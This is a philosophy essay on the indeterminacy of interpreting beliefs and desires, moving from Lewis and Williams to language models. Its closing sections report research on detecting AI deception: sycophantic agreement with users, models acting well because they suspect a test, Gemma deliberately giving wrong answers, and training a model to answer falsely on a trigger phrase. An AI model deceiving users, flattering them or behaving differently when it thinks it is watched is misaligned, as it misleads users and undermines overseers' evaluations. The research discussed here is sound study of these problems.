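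Meacham and Weisberg point out that we could describe a bank machine as a human teller with a tireless work ethic, but this wouldn't make it one. They also imagine that Sherlock Holmes, who maximises expected utility, suffers a blow to the head that gives him the credences and utilities of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences unchanged. He now wants Irene Adler to be in danger and is confident that a certain course of action would endanger her, but he still prefers to keep her safe. The theorem therefore still assigns Holmes his old credences and utilities, although he no longer has them.

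An interpretationist can reply that the example is impossible. If having certain credences consists in being best interpreted as having them, and only Holmes's old credences fit his preferences, then he still has the old ones. Meacham and Weisberg anticipate this and answer that it adds an assumption the theorem doesn't prove. They are right, but the assumption has some appeal, because if Holmes's supposed new beliefs never affected anything he preferred, felt or noticed, it would be hard to see why anyone should call them his beliefs.

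However, the example leaves open whether they have such effects. Meacham and Weisberg note that beliefs are connected with emotion, perception and memory as well as preference. If Holmes smiled at the news that Adler was in danger, and showed no surprise at events that only Moriarty had expected, an interpreter would have some reason to ascribe Moriarty's beliefs to him, even though his choices fit his old ones perfectly.

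## Constraints on interpretation beyond choice

Holmes's smile would give us evidence about him that his choices don't. The second premise of the argument for indeterminacy is that nothing beyond behaviour and the principles of interpretation fixes what a person believes, wants and means. Whether any serious rival interpretations remain depends on what those principles are, and on whether facts about perception, feeling or a person's history can settle what choices leave open.

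### Lewis's argument from evidence and choice

Lewis argued in 1983, in *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, that perverse systems of belief and desire can fit everything a person ever experiences and does. Elliott spells out the argument with a model agent called Typikarl, whose beliefs, desires and choices are connected exactly as they are in a typical person. Typikarl has a credence in every possible world (a complete way things could be) and a fixed utility for each one. He learns by conditionalisation and chooses the most desirable option by Jeffrey's formula.

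We can group possible worlds by putting two together if Typikarl has the same experiences and does the same things in both. The three ways life might be going for the cousin who never writes formed one such group. As there, an interpreter can move credence and utility around within a group without changing any prediction, as long as the group's total credence and average utility stay the same.

Another group might consist of two worlds in which Typikarl sees rain and takes his umbrella:

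| Beyond the solar system | Credence | Utility | Swapped credence | Swapped utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Galaxies, as astronomers describe them | 0.39 | 6 | 0.01 | 2 |
| Nothing except incoming light | 0.01 | 2 | 0.39 | 6 |

The group has a total credence of 0.4 and an average utility of 5.9 on both interpretations. If the interpreter makes the same kind of swap in every group, Typikarl goes from being confident that there are distant galaxies to being confident that there are none.

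New evidence doesn't help. Unless it excludes the whole group, conditionalisation scales up both credences in proportion and leaves the average utility at 5.9.

The farmer's interpreters disagree about her harvest. She will live to see whether it is poor or excellent, so those possibilities belong to different groups and Lewis's swap can't exchange them. The Jeffrey transformation can still change her credences in them. A constraint that settles what Typikarl thinks about galaxies may therefore do nothing to settle what the farmer thinks about her harvest.

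### The bubble problem

Williams (2016), in *Representational Scepticism*, turns Lewis's brief sketch into a full argument. Karl sees a pile of banknotes on the far end of a seesaw and hits the near end to send the notes flying up so he can catch them. On the ordinary interpretation, he thinks he lives in a world like ours and would rather be rich than poor in it. On the rival interpretation, he thinks that things behave normally only in a bubble a few hundred miles across, and he would rather be rich than poor in such a world. He gives almost no credence to normal worlds and is indifferent among them. Both interpretations explain why he hits the seesaw.

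The method works for the rest of Karl's life too. His bubble is the part of the world that is enough to determine what evidence he receives and what he does. For every world he thinks he might be in, there is another that contains an exact copy of his bubble and nothing else. Karl's experiences and actions are the same in both worlds, so the two worlds belong to one group. An interpreter can swap the worlds' credences and utilities, as Lewis did, or give all the group's credence to the one that contains only the bubble. The interpreter can also assign Karl credences and utilities only for whole groups. Karl then has opinions and concerns only about his immediate surroundings.

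If these interpretations are as good as the ordinary one, there is no fact about whether an astronomer is thinking about stars or only about a region in which it is as if there were stars. A follower of George Berkeley could accept the argument and deny that there is any world beyond experience. There would then be no difference between the full world and the empty one for the astronomer to think about. Williams instead takes the argument as a reason to look for further constraints, as Lewis did.

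The size of the bubble depends on what people perceive and do. It includes the stars if Karl sees the stars themselves, but it shrinks to his own mind if, strictly speaking, he sees only colours and shapes and does nothing except will his limbs to move. The argument also works when evidence is uncertain. Suppose a glimpse in poor light makes Karl 90 percent confident that there is a dagger in front of him. His new credences are a weighted average of those he would have if certain there was a dagger and those he would have if certain there was none. Two interpretations that agree about the groups in both cases will also agree about them after averaging.

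Causal decision theory, which Lewis himself accepted, causes more trouble for his swap. On this theory, a person evaluates an act separately under each hypothesis about the background that she can't influence, and weights the results by her credence in each hypothesis. She doesn't treat her act as evidence about the background. In a slightly altered version of Williams's example, a politician is deciding whether to announce a new tax, and gives a small credence to there being hellfire outside her bubble:

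| Outside the bubble | Act | Credence | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary world | Announce | 0.49 | 10 |
| Ordinary world | Keep quiet | 0.49 | 0 |
| Hellfire | Announce | 0.01 | −100 |
| Hellfire | Keep quiet | 0.01 | −80 |

Her credence in hellfire is 0.02, so the two acts are worth:

Announce: 0.98 × 10 + 0.02 × (−100) = 7.8

Keep quiet: 0.98 × 0 + 0.02 × (−80) = −1.6

Now swap the figures for the two worlds in which she makes the announcement. Jeffrey's theory gives the same values as before. But her credence in hellfire has risen to 0.5, so on causal decision theory the acts are worth:

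Announce: 0.5 × (−100) + 0.5 × 10 = −45

Keep quiet: 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × (−80) = −40

She should now keep quiet, so the swapped interpretation predicts a different choice. Williams restores the argument by swapping the utilities for keeping quiet as well. Her credence in hellfire becomes 0.98, but hellfire now has the utilities that the ordinary world had, and the acts again have expected utilities of 7.8 and −1.6. This is the same move as reversing rain and dry weather throughout an interpretation of the woman at the window.

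### Charity about truth and evidence

One version of charity favours the interpretation on which most of a person's beliefs are true. It excludes the bubble interpretation, because there are stars and Karl would be wrong about them. But it leaves no room for the reasonable errors that Lewis wanted interpreters to ascribe. Siantonas (2023) reviews the history of the principle in *Knowledge and Content* and concludes that we make most sense of people by interpreting them as believing well, which needn't mean believing truly.

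Philosophers disagree about what believing well involves. Timothy Williamson favours the interpretation on which a person knows the most, while Siantonas prefers the one on which she is best disposed to gain knowledge. A traveller who relies on the station's timetable boards will generally know more about the trains than one who relies on overheard staff conversations, even if the boards are sometimes wrong. Other things being equal, we should interpret a traveller as trusting the boards.

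Lewis's later version, which he calls humanity, is a set of presumptions about what people find plausible before they have evidence and what they want for its own sake. Elliott, in *Radical Misinterpretation*, quotes Lewis's remark that "a bedrock craving for a saucer of mud would be unintelligible". These presumptions exclude the bubble interpretation too, since people don't normally start life inclined to think that the world stops just beyond what they will ever observe.

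These constraints do less to rule out rival interpretations of the farmer. Her record of past harvests may favour the original credence of 0.2 in an excellent one, but 0.28 may also be reasonable if she has just bought better seed. She also dreads failure more on the revised figures, but that is understandable in someone with debts. Charity probably excludes a value of c that makes her almost certain of a bad harvest after decades of good ones, but it seems to allow a range of other values.

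### Natural contents

Lewis also thinks that some contents are more eligible than others to be what someone believes or wants. His standard example is Nelson Goodman's predicate "grue", which applies to a thing examined before a certain date if it is green, and to any other thing if it is blue. Someone who has seen only green emeralds before that date has also seen only grue ones. We still take her to expect the next emerald to be green, even if the date has passed. Lewis would likewise refuse to interpret anyone as having a basic desire to live for an even number of weeks if born on a Monday and to live a long time otherwise.

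Lewis holds that green is more eligible than grue because it is more natural. He ranks properties by how directly we could define them in terms of the properties of fundamental physics. This ranking gives an interpreter a reason to reject contents that group unrelated things together.

Williams points out that philosophers developed this idea mainly for words, where an interpreter assigns a property to each predicate and can compare the properties. It is much harder to apply to a whole system of credences and utilities unless thought is like a language. Naturalness also may not count against the bubble. The proposition that there is nothing beyond a certain distance isn't gerrymandered the way grue is, although a world whose regularities suddenly stop there may be. And the two rival interpretations of the farmer both concern excellent, good, poor and failed harvests, so a preference for natural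 contents can't decide between them. Elliott thinks commentators have paid too much attention to naturalness, which was only one of several constraints Lewis proposed.

Williams (2021), in *Reply to Critics*, argues that contents should be natural because we use general concepts to explain what we observe, and unnatural properties are too "impotent" to explain anything. An interpretation that attributes thoughts about such properties to someone represents that person as worse at responding to evidence. Imogen Dickie objects with an example in which red balls always seem to turn upwards, but only because a demon hits them with a tennis racquet on a whim. Redness explains nothing there, yet a woman watching the balls surely has thoughts about red things. Williams replies that her explanation in terms of redness is false but still good, because it is simple, fits what she has seen and uses a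 property of the right kind. The reply is plausible, but it makes naturalness part of reasoning well.

### The typical role of a state

Lewis later held that Karl's beliefs depend on the best interpretation of his kind, and this view also constrains interpretation. As Elliott explains it, an interpreter starts by assigning content to physical states that recur in many people, based on what typically causes those states and what they typically cause.

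This excludes interpretations that fit only what Karl has actually done. He may be afraid of clowns even if he has never seen one, because he is in a state that would make him run from someone with a red nose and silly shoes. The interpretation of one state also restricts the interpretation of others. If thunder put Karl into his present state, his present credences should be his earlier credences updated on the thunder. His earlier credences must also make sense of what he would have done without the thunder.

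Williams describes an interpretation on which the subject is always certain that the only act open to her is the one she performs. This trivially makes all her choices rational, since she never thinks she has an alternative. Elliott thinks Lewis can exclude this interpretation, because nobody who began with reasonable opinions and had a normal life would come to have such beliefs.

The other rival interpretations are harder to exclude in this way. Lewis's swap fits what Typikarl would do after any evidence he might receive, and Typikarl is by definition typical of his kind. If an interpreter makes the same swap for everyone, each state keeps its place in the network of causes and effects. Elliott accepts this and says that we need Lewis's presumptions about reasonable belief and desire to choose between the interpretations.

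### Substantive rationality

Williams's own solution, in *The Metaphysics of Representation* (2020), is to choose the interpretation that makes a person most substantively rational. Structural rationality requires coherence, such as choosing means that suit one's ends, while substantive rationality also requires responding to good reasons. Williams treats the contents of perceptions and of decisions to move as already settled, and uses them to interpret beliefs and desires.

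Pautz (2021) illustrates this with Sally, a prehistoric human without a language, who sees a ripe tomato and picks it. An interpreter could say that she believes there is a chunk of mud in front of her and wants to eat mud. Picking it would then be a sensible way to get what she wants. But she perceives something red and round, which gives her a reason to believe that it is a tomato and no reason to believe that it is mud. Similarly, the bubble interpretation fails because Karl's evidence doesn't support the belief that the regularities he observes stop at the edge of his bubble.

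Chalmers, in *Interpretivism and Inferentialism*, doubts that rationality of this kind helps to determine content. We can easily imagine people who are entirely amoral or who expect the future to be unlike the past, but people who reject the simplest deductions are much harder to imagine. This shows that inductive rationality isn't necessary for having beliefs, but Williams needn't claim that it is. As Chalmers says, somebody who failed to learn from experience would behave oddly, and an interpreter would have to take that into account. The supposed bubble believer, however, behaves exactly like everyone else, so his conduct gives an interpreter no reason to attribute the strange belief to him.

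A more serious difficulty is who decides what is reasonable. Hattiangadi's (2021) *Substantive Radical Interpretation and the Problem of Underdetermination* takes up the problem for accounts like Williams's, and Hattiangadi and Stefánsson's objection to charity applies to his solution. They point out that if three people with different desires, beliefs and evidence interpret Karla charitably, each will interpret her differently. Williams can answer that he means what is in fact reasonable, not what an interpreter thinks is reasonable. That would probably exclude the bubble, but the facts about reasonableness might still leave more than one interpretation of Karla.

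In *Representation and Rationality*, Buchanan and Dogramaci pose a dilemma for Lewis, Williams and Pautz, based on the dispute between permissivists, who hold that the same evidence can make different credences rational, and defenders of uniqueness, who deny it. If permissivists are right, the farmer's records might justify a credence of either 0.2 or 0.28 in an excellent harvest, and both her interpreters could interpret her as fully rational. If uniqueness is true, only one credence is rational, and an interpreter who always chose the most rational account would attribute it to her even if she was really a pessimist, provided that c could be adjusted to fit her choices.

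Elliott argues that Lewis never told interpreters to maximise rationality. We ordinarily expect people to be roughly rational and to make mistakes, so the best interpretation of the farmer may well be one on which she is a little too pessimistic. This seems right about people, and it means we don't have to interpret every pessimist's forecasts as perfectly accurate. But a looser standard also excludes fewer rival interpretations.

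### Causes and biological functions

Causal accounts of content start from what normally produces a state. If rain regularly causes a certain state in the woman at the window, that is a reason to interpret the state as a perception of rain. The reversed interpretation, on which the sight of rain convinces her that it is dry, then conflicts with this causal constraint as well as with charity.

The cause of a perception doesn't by itself determine what the perception represents, as Davidson's example of the child and the cows showed. Teleological accounts appeal to biological function as well. Williams adopts Karen Neander's version, on which Sally's visual state represents something red and round because its function is to respond to things of that sort. On Lewis's view, according to Elliott, what a perception represents also depends on what it leads to. If round things cause a state, but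 the state never leads anyone to act as if something round were there, it is a poor candidate for a perception of roundness.

Chalmers thinks the contents of perception are enough to solve the bubble problem without substantive rationality. Suppose Karl's bubble extends 100 metres. His perceptions can represent two things as a metre apart, and if his thoughts inherit that content, he can combine it with numbers to think about objects 200 metres away. His thought is then about something outside the bubble, and an interpreter isn't free to reassign it.

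This is a good reply to the claim that Karl can't think about distant things. It assumes that thoughts have parts that recur, as words do, and that perception can pass content on to them. But the reply doesn't show how confident Karl is that there is anything 200 metres away. Similarly, a causal account might establish that one of the farmer's thoughts is about poor harvests without settling whether her credence is 0.3 or 0.24.

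Functions also depend on history, so if an exact physical duplicate of Sally formed by chance in a world with no other living things, the duplicate's states would have no functions. On Williams's view, her experience would then not represent a tomato and would give her no reason to believe that one is there. Williams accepts this, but admits that it takes effort not to think of the duplicate's experience as representing something.

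### Conscious experience

Pautz thinks the duplicate does have such a reason. On his view, how things look to Sally depends only on what goes on inside her, and an experience in which something looks red and round thereby represents something red and round. The experience gives her a reason to believe that such a thing is there, and the best interpretation assigns her beliefs that fit her reasons. Williams denies that the duplicate has any reason, because he thinks reasons to believe arise only in a system whose function is to produce true beliefs. Neither side has a decisive example, but Pautz's view of the duplicate is more natural.

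Pautz extends the idea to desire. Someone in terrible pain has a reason to want it to stop, and it is hard to see how an interpretation on which she is indifferent to it could be correct. This matters because most of the other constraints apply more directly to beliefs than to desires. If a toothache were equally bad for the farmer after a poor harvest and after an excellent one, it could serve as the constant prize that Savage's method requires. But the reason that pain provides has no set numerical strength, and, as Bradley observed of amusement and grief, the value of an experience can depend on what else has happened.

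Experience is also a limited source of content. Pautz doubts Sally could believe there are at least 1,920,762,973 people on Earth, however rich her experience, and thinks people need a public language for beliefs like that. Williams replies that Sally could form such a belief without language if her memory were good enough. She might count sheep into a pen by keeping a memory of each one, and nothing in principle limits the number.

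Pautz and Williams also disagree about whether hidden facts inside a person can fix what the person believes. Pautz imagines that people think in an inner language, and that one morning a man's inner words for red and green swap for ten seconds. His experiences and his dispositions to speak and act stay the same. Pautz finds it obvious that the man's beliefs about colours don't change, and objects that Williams's theory might imply that they do. Williams responds by imagining a being that has Sally's experiences and dispositions but produces its behaviour from an enormous look-up table. He says it would be "as dumb as a toaster". Both judgements could be correct, since how a being produces its behaviour may matter to whether it has beliefs at all, even if some internal changes make no difference to what it believes.

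### Simplicity

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann (2018) proved a result that counts against trying to avoid these disputes by choosing the simplest interpretation that fits. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, they asked whether a machine could learn what people want by watching what they do.

They divide an explanation of behaviour into a reward function and a planner. The reward function assigns numbers to what happens, much as utilities do. The planner is a rule that turns a reward function into a policy, which specifies what the person does in each situation. The planner includes the person's beliefs, biases and rule of choice. A planner and a reward function are compatible with someone's behaviour if together they yield that person's policy.

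Armstrong and Mindermann show that every reward function is compatible with any behaviour, given a suitable planner, because the planner can ignore the rewards and output that behaviour. They then measure the complexity of a pair, consisting of a planner and a reward function, by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Some absurd pairs are more complex than the simplest compatible pair by at most a fixed length, which depends on the programming language but not on the person.

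The woman at the window has a policy of carrying an umbrella when it rains and leaving it behind when it is dry. One interpretation gives her a reward of 1 for following this policy and 0 for departing from it, with a planner that picks the act with the highest reward. This yields her policy, although it gives her no interest in staying dry. A second interpretation changes each 1 to −1 and has the planner pick the act with the lowest reward. On a rainy day, taking the umbrella then scores −1 and leaving it scores 0, so she takes it. This interpretation also yields her policy, but it implies that she always does what she likes least.

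The proof starts from the simplest compatible pair, whose planner produces her policy when run on its reward function. A second program, the same for everyone, can convert any policy into the rewards just described and add the planner that minimises them. The program for the absurd pair therefore needs to be longer than the program for the simplest pair by at most a fixed amount. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the true account of a person is probably more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to distinguish the acts that express what she wants from her mistakes.

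Simplicity also doesn't decide between the farmer's two sets of figures. The formulas that turn her original figures into the revised ones also turn the revised ones back, with −c in place of c, so neither set is the simple one from which the other departs.

Daniel Kokotajlo objected in a 2019 reply that a similar argument would apply to physics, where laws and initial conditions together produce the history of the universe. A physicist could put nearly all the information into the laws, yet we don't conclude that simplicity is useless for telling laws from initial conditions. The comparison is a fair warning against expecting too much from the theorem. However, physicists can test the same laws on many different initial conditions. To test the woman's planner on different desires, an interpreter would first have to know when her desires had changed.

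In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (2019), Rohin Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner from the behaviour of simulated agents with known biases. They had to assume either that they knew the rewards for some tasks or that the agent was close to optimal. Learning the planner could give better estimates of the rewards than assuming the wrong bias, but the approximations that made the planner learnable reduced accuracy by more than learning it improved it. They concluded that, for the foreseeable future, such methods would need some prior knowledge of how people go wrong.

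## Why a language model's outputs leave both its beliefs and its goals open

Someone interpreting another person starts with a fair idea of what people want and what mistakes they make, because the interpreter is a person too. Nobody can start with such knowledge of a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A language model is a large network of numerical weights that takes in text and assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that might come next. The text it responds to, including any instructions, is called the prompt. A chatbot writes a reply by picking a likely next word or fragment, adding it to the text and repeating the process. Developers first train the network to predict existing text, and then usually adjust it to produce replies that people or other models rate highly.

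### Why interpretationists consider models at all

Interpretationists can treat a language model as a possible believer without first deciding whether it is conscious, as Lederman and Mahowald (2024) explain in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*. Interpretationists ask whether ascribing beliefs, desires and intentions to a system explains its behaviour well. A good explanation predicts accurately, covers a wide range of circumstances and is easy to use. Someone could explain an apple's fall by its desire to reach the ground, but we have no independent way of telling when an apple has this desire, so the explanation predicts almost nothing.

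Suppose a user tells a model that Lu is a professor of French history and asks what Lu is like. The model might reply that Lu does research, holds office hours and reads French. The network's weights explain this reply, but nobody could work through all the arithmetic to predict the next one. It is much easier to predict it by supposing that the model has ordinary beliefs about professors and believes Lu is a professor of French history. This can work even when the model makes something up. If it adds, without evidence, that Lu teaches at Harvard, an interpreter who ascribes that belief can predict that it will say Lu's office is in Cambridge. But if its answers about everything were wildly inconsistent, interpretationists would deny that it had beliefs.

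Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman call their version of the view "objective interpretationism". In a comment on the blog pauldfr, Goldstein compares beliefs with tectonic plates, which exist if and only if the best theory of geology includes them. On his view, beliefs and desires likewise exist if and only if the best theory of behaviour includes them, whether or not the system contains structures that match them.

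Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, are more cautious. A slight change in the wording of a question can change a model's answer, so it is hard to see the answers as means to a single goal. They think this instability may be the most serious threat to ascribing beliefs and desires to models. Models that plan, write and test software over many steps provide better evidence of goals, although a user's instructions set those goals. Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that the question is still open.

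These arguments concern whether some set of beliefs and desires explains a model's behaviour well. An interpreter also has to find out which set the model has, and two sets fit the conversation about Lu. The model may believe that there is a professor called Lu and want to describe that person accurately. Or it may have no opinion about whether Lu exists, but believe that the user wants a plausible description and want to supply it. Both hypotheses predict that the model would mention the office hours and the office in Cambridge, and they are about equally easy to use.

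### Three explanations of a false reply

A novelist tells a model that the hero of her draft stands on a bridge over the Danube in Prague. She then asks which river runs through Prague. The model replies, "The Danube runs through Prague." The river is the Vltava.

A model that was well informed, valued only truth and took the question literally would have named the Vltava. An interpreter can explain the reply by changing any one of these features:

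- **Credence.** The model is mistaken about the river.
- **Utility.** The model knows better, but agreeing with the novelist matters more to it than telling the truth.
- **Truth conditions.** The model is playing along with the novel. The words keep their ordinary meanings, but an unspoken "in the novel" makes the reply true if and only if the Danube runs through Prague in the story.

The figures below assume the river is one of the two. On the last interpretation, the model has credence 0.8 that the Danube runs through Prague in the novel, because the novelist might still change her draft.

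| Interpretation | Credence that the Danube runs through the real Prague | Value of a true reply | Value of agreeing with the draft | Expected utility of "Danube" | Expected utility of "Vltava" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed, truthful, literal | 0.2 | 10 | 0 | 2 | 8 |
| Mistaken | 0.8 | 10 | 0 | 8 | 2 |
| Aiming to please | 0.2 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 8 | 2 |
| Playing a part | 0.2 | 10 | 0 | 8 | 2 |

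For example, if the model aims to please, "Danube" is worth 0.2 × 2.5 + 7.5 = 8 and "Vltava" is worth 0.8 × 2.5 = 2. "Danube" is better by the same amount under all three explanations, so the reply gives no reason to prefer one explanation to another.

Further prompts could separate them. Each of these would begin a new conversation:

| Prompt | Mistaken | Aiming to please | Playing a part |
|---|---|---|---|
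| Asks which river runs through Prague, without mentioning a novel | Danube | Vltava | Vltava |
| Asks the same for a travel guide whose draft has the Danube | Danube | Danube | Vltava |
| Asks the same for a novel whose draft has the Elbe | Danube | Elbe | Elbe |
| Asks which sea a bottle dropped from a bridge in Prague would reach | Black Sea | North Sea | North Sea |

The first two prompts would be enough if the predictions were reliable. The novelist could also continue the original conversation. If she asked about the real city, a model that was playing a part should name the Vltava, and if she said she wanted her mistakes corrected, a model that aimed to please should do the same.

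But someone who thinks the model aims to please can explain almost any answer by changing their assumption about what the model believes the user wants. If the model corrects the travel writer, for example, it may believe that travel writers like accuracy. The predictions also assume that the model has the same beliefs and goals in each conversation, which may be false.

The reply might not depend on any belief about Prague either, since the model may just tend to repeat names from the prompt. Browning and Theunissen (2026), in *The Problem of Apparently Irrational AI*, compare such cases with conduct that social scientists find strange in other cultures, and argue that it is sometimes right to call behaviour irrational and explain it in non-rational terms. One such error wouldn't show that the model has no beliefs. Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, point out that children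 make things up and give irrelevant answers, and nobody concludes that they have no minds.

### Uncertain beliefs and uncertain goals

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, discuss why models are harder to interpret than animals. They ask how to test a method for detecting when an AI system deliberately tries to create a false belief in order to achieve something. Such a test needs examples that researchers can confidently label honest or deceptive, and the right label depends on what the model believed and wanted.

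Smith and colleagues point out that we can infer animals' beliefs from their actions because we are fairly sure about their desires, which mostly concern feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating. If a hungry dog walks past a covered bowl of meat, we can infer that it doesn't know the meat is there. With a language model, both the beliefs and the goals are uncertain. Developers know what they trained the model to do, but Smith and colleagues doubt that this is what it wants. Similarly, evolution favoured animals that left many descendants, but animals don't think about how many they will leave.

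Speech and action are also harder to separate with a language model. The woman at the window said "Tesk amu" and then took her umbrella, so her interpreter could compare her words with an act. In an ordinary conversation, a model's assertions are its only acts. If it names the Danube in one conversation and the Vltava in another, it does nothing else that would show which answer it relies on. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that producing text can be a full form of action, since we would not deny beliefs to a person who could act only by writing. That seems right, but we would know much more about what such a person wanted. Models that use software tools do more than talk, and experimenters can test whether their decisions fit their stated beliefs. Smith and colleagues think such models may provide clearer evidence, though they warn that a model's behavior in a realistic task often has more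 possible explanations.

Researchers often find out what a model believes in one conversation, then count it as lying if it contradicts that belief in another. Smith and colleagues argue that the second prompt may have changed the belief. They told Google's model Gemini, in its standing instructions, that it was Qwen, another company's model. Gemini then presented itself as Qwen, and they found it very difficult to get Gemini to stop. They also used prompts from MASK, a test of honesty. One of these casts the model as a secret agent who has to tell the President whether there has been a security breach. After these prompts, when they told Gemini that it could stop role-playing and asked it about itself, it almost always identified itself as Gemini again.

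They conclude that the Qwen prompt probably changed what Gemini believed about itself, whereas the MASK prompts led it to play a part. They report that telling Gemini to "pretend" to be Qwen did not have the same lasting effect, which suggests that Gemini wasn't just following instructions when told "You are Qwen". This is good evidence that the two prompts work differently, but weaker evidence of a change in belief. A model whose goal was to follow instructions might treat "You are Qwen" as a stricter instruction than "Pretend you are Qwen", and keep acting as Qwen without believing that it was Qwen.

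Sometimes a model's own output helps to settle which beliefs and goals it has. Smith and colleagues gave Gemma, a smaller Google model, a multiple-choice question about viruses. The prompt told it to reply only with a letter and added that a correct answer would help the user make a biological weapon. Gemma often chose a wrong letter and then explained that it had done so to disrupt the user's plan. A model trying to fool the user would not have revealed that the answer was deliberately wrong. Smith and colleagues think Gemma was probably trying to refuse while obeying the instruction to give a letter.

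When asked what job the writer of each MASK prompt probably had, Gemini often answered that the writer was an AI researcher. A model's good conduct may therefore reflect either good aims or a belief that someone is testing it.

Smith and colleagues accept that some indeterminacy may remain whatever researchers do. For example, if you have left your keycard at home, there may be no fact about whether you believe it is in the bedroom or just somewhere in the house. This example is reassuring because it concerns only how precisely to describe a belief, but the explanations of the Danube reply differ on whether the model is wrong about the river.

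### Whether the words have their usual meanings

Everyone so far has taken the model's word "Danube" to refer to the Danube. A radical interpreter isn't entitled to assume this, and some philosophers think a model's words refer to nothing.

In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that words have meanings on a particular occasion only because of a speaker's intentions. In one of their examples, Sita sees something stuck in a window, mistakes it for the flying animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment, so they take her to mean that kind of bat. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what she said was false. If so, her intention determined what "bat" meant, even though her listeners naturally understood it differently.

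They extend the argument to words that aren't ambiguous within a single language. Any string of letters could belong to countless possible languages, and they think it takes a speaker's intention to determine whose conventions apply. For example, "There is something in the boot" can be about a car in British English but is about footwear in Canadian English. They hold that models trained only on text can't have the necessary intentions, so the models' outputs are meaningless, although readers can still learn from them.

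An interpretationist will reject the claim that language models lack intentions if ascribing intentions to them explains their behaviour well. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, instead reject the claim that meaning requires intentions. They think that chatbots may well have no intention to communicate, but that words in a public language can mean something the speaker did not have in mind. In their example, a doctor writes "Don't forget the test at 4pm" to a child but accidentally sends it to a nurse, who carries out a test at four. The nurse can fairly claim to have followed the doctor's instructions.

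Stone and Stojnić add that people who criticise chatbots usually assume that the outputs mean something. When the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT about her essays, it attributed lines to her that she hadn't written. We can call that output false only if it made a claim about what she wrote.

Lederman and Mahowald offer another way for words to have meaning without the model's having intentions. A sentence photocopied by accident is still meaningful because a person wrote the original. A model's output can inherit meaning from its training text in a similar way, even when the sentence is new. This explanation is less convincing for new names. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to describe a historical figure of its choice under an invented name. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who helped to lead the French Revolution and died in the reaction against the Terror. The name seems to refer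 to Robespierre, but it could not have inherited that reference from the training text. The reference would be easy to explain if the model intended to refer to Robespierre, and Lederman and Mahowald count this as some evidence that models have intentions.

The case for public meaning is stronger, at least for a plain sentence about a river. Public meaning lets a model's interpreter start from the usual truth conditions of English sentences, which Davidson's interpreter couldn't do. The model's interpreter therefore needn't take seriously the idea that the model means the Vltava by "Danube".

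But he still can't infer that the model believes what its sentences mean. The doctor's message had an ordinary meaning without expressing any belief about the nurse's duties. Goldstein and Levinstein imagine someone who reads French sentences aloud phonetically without knowing the language. Whether the sentences are meaningful is a separate question from whether the speaker has a mind, and knowing what they mean wouldn't tell us what the speaker thinks.

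Training can also change how a model's answers relate to its beliefs. Suppose developers train a model to answer incorrectly whenever a certain phrase appears in the prompt. Smith and colleagues point out that the model might still know these answers are false, or it might now believe that the phrase changes which answers are right, like someone playing a game in which "yes" means no. The answers are false in ordinary English either way, but the model contradicts its own beliefs only in the first case.

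### What an interpreter of models gains

In other ways, models are much easier to study than people. No interpreter can return the woman to the same window on the same rainy morning with no memory of the first time. A researcher with a copy of a network can run the novelist's prompt a thousand times to see whether the Danube reply was a fluke, and can reproduce a reply by also repeating the random choices that selected its words.

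The researcher may also be able to see the probability the network gave to each possible reply, including "Vltava". Unlike a person's choice, these probabilities rank all the replies. But they are not credences or utilities. A probability of 0.3 for "Vltava" might result from doubt about the river or from a weak desire to correct the user.

Researchers can change one feature of a prompt and keep the rest the same. Smith and colleagues recommend such tests for distinguishing deliberate deception from a trained response. They give the analogy of a dog that whines at the door as if it needs the toilet, then plays in the garden. The dog may want to mislead its owner, or it may just have learned that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining at an owner who is obviously sceptical, the second explanation is more likely. Researchers can run thousands of such variations on a model, for instance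 by changing the novel to a travel guide.

Knowing how a model was trained can make some goals more plausible before any test begins. Stone and Stojnić cite research showing that people who rate replies often prefer one that convincingly supports a user's mistake to one that corrects it. Training on such ratings seems to encourage sycophancy, a tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. This is a reason to suspect that the model named the Danube to please the novelist. But the same training might have produced a habit of agreeing without any desire to please.

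Developers can try to give a model a known belief by training it on documents that present a false claim as fact. Smith and colleagues report that this sometimes fails, especially when the claim is implausible. To find out whether the training worked, researchers must still interpret the model's behaviour, much as before.

Many models write out their reasoning before they reply. A plan in that reasoning to humour the novelist would be strong evidence that the model aimed to please. Smith and colleagues think such statements usually settle whether a current model is being deceptive, but a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it reached its answer. The lack of a written plan also wouldn't show that the model had no such aim. Researchers can also examine the network's internal activity, but they then have to decide what it represents.

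A complete record of how the model responds to every possible prompt would not by itself settle its beliefs and goals. That record would be the model's policy, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that a suitable planner can reconcile a policy with any reward function. The interpreter therefore has to assume something about how the model pursues its goals, for example that a model that aims to please will correct a user who has asked for corrections. Controlled tests make an odd interpretation harder to defend, because its defender has to add a new assumption for each result that doesn't fit.

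### Which thing has the belief

It matters whether replies in different conversations come from the same believer. One network can take part in many conversations at once and write the words of several characters in each. The believer might therefore be the network, the conversation or a persona (a character with a recognisable way of responding).

Chalmers (2026), in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that we talk to a virtual entity that belongs to a particular conversation and its memory, rather than to the abstract model or the hardware. He calls this entity a quasi-agent with quasi-beliefs. Something has a quasi-belief if we can interpret its behavior as that of something with the belief, whether or not it really has the belief. Goldstein makes a similar proposal about real beliefs, and thinks that looking for one set of beliefs for a whole model is often a mistake.

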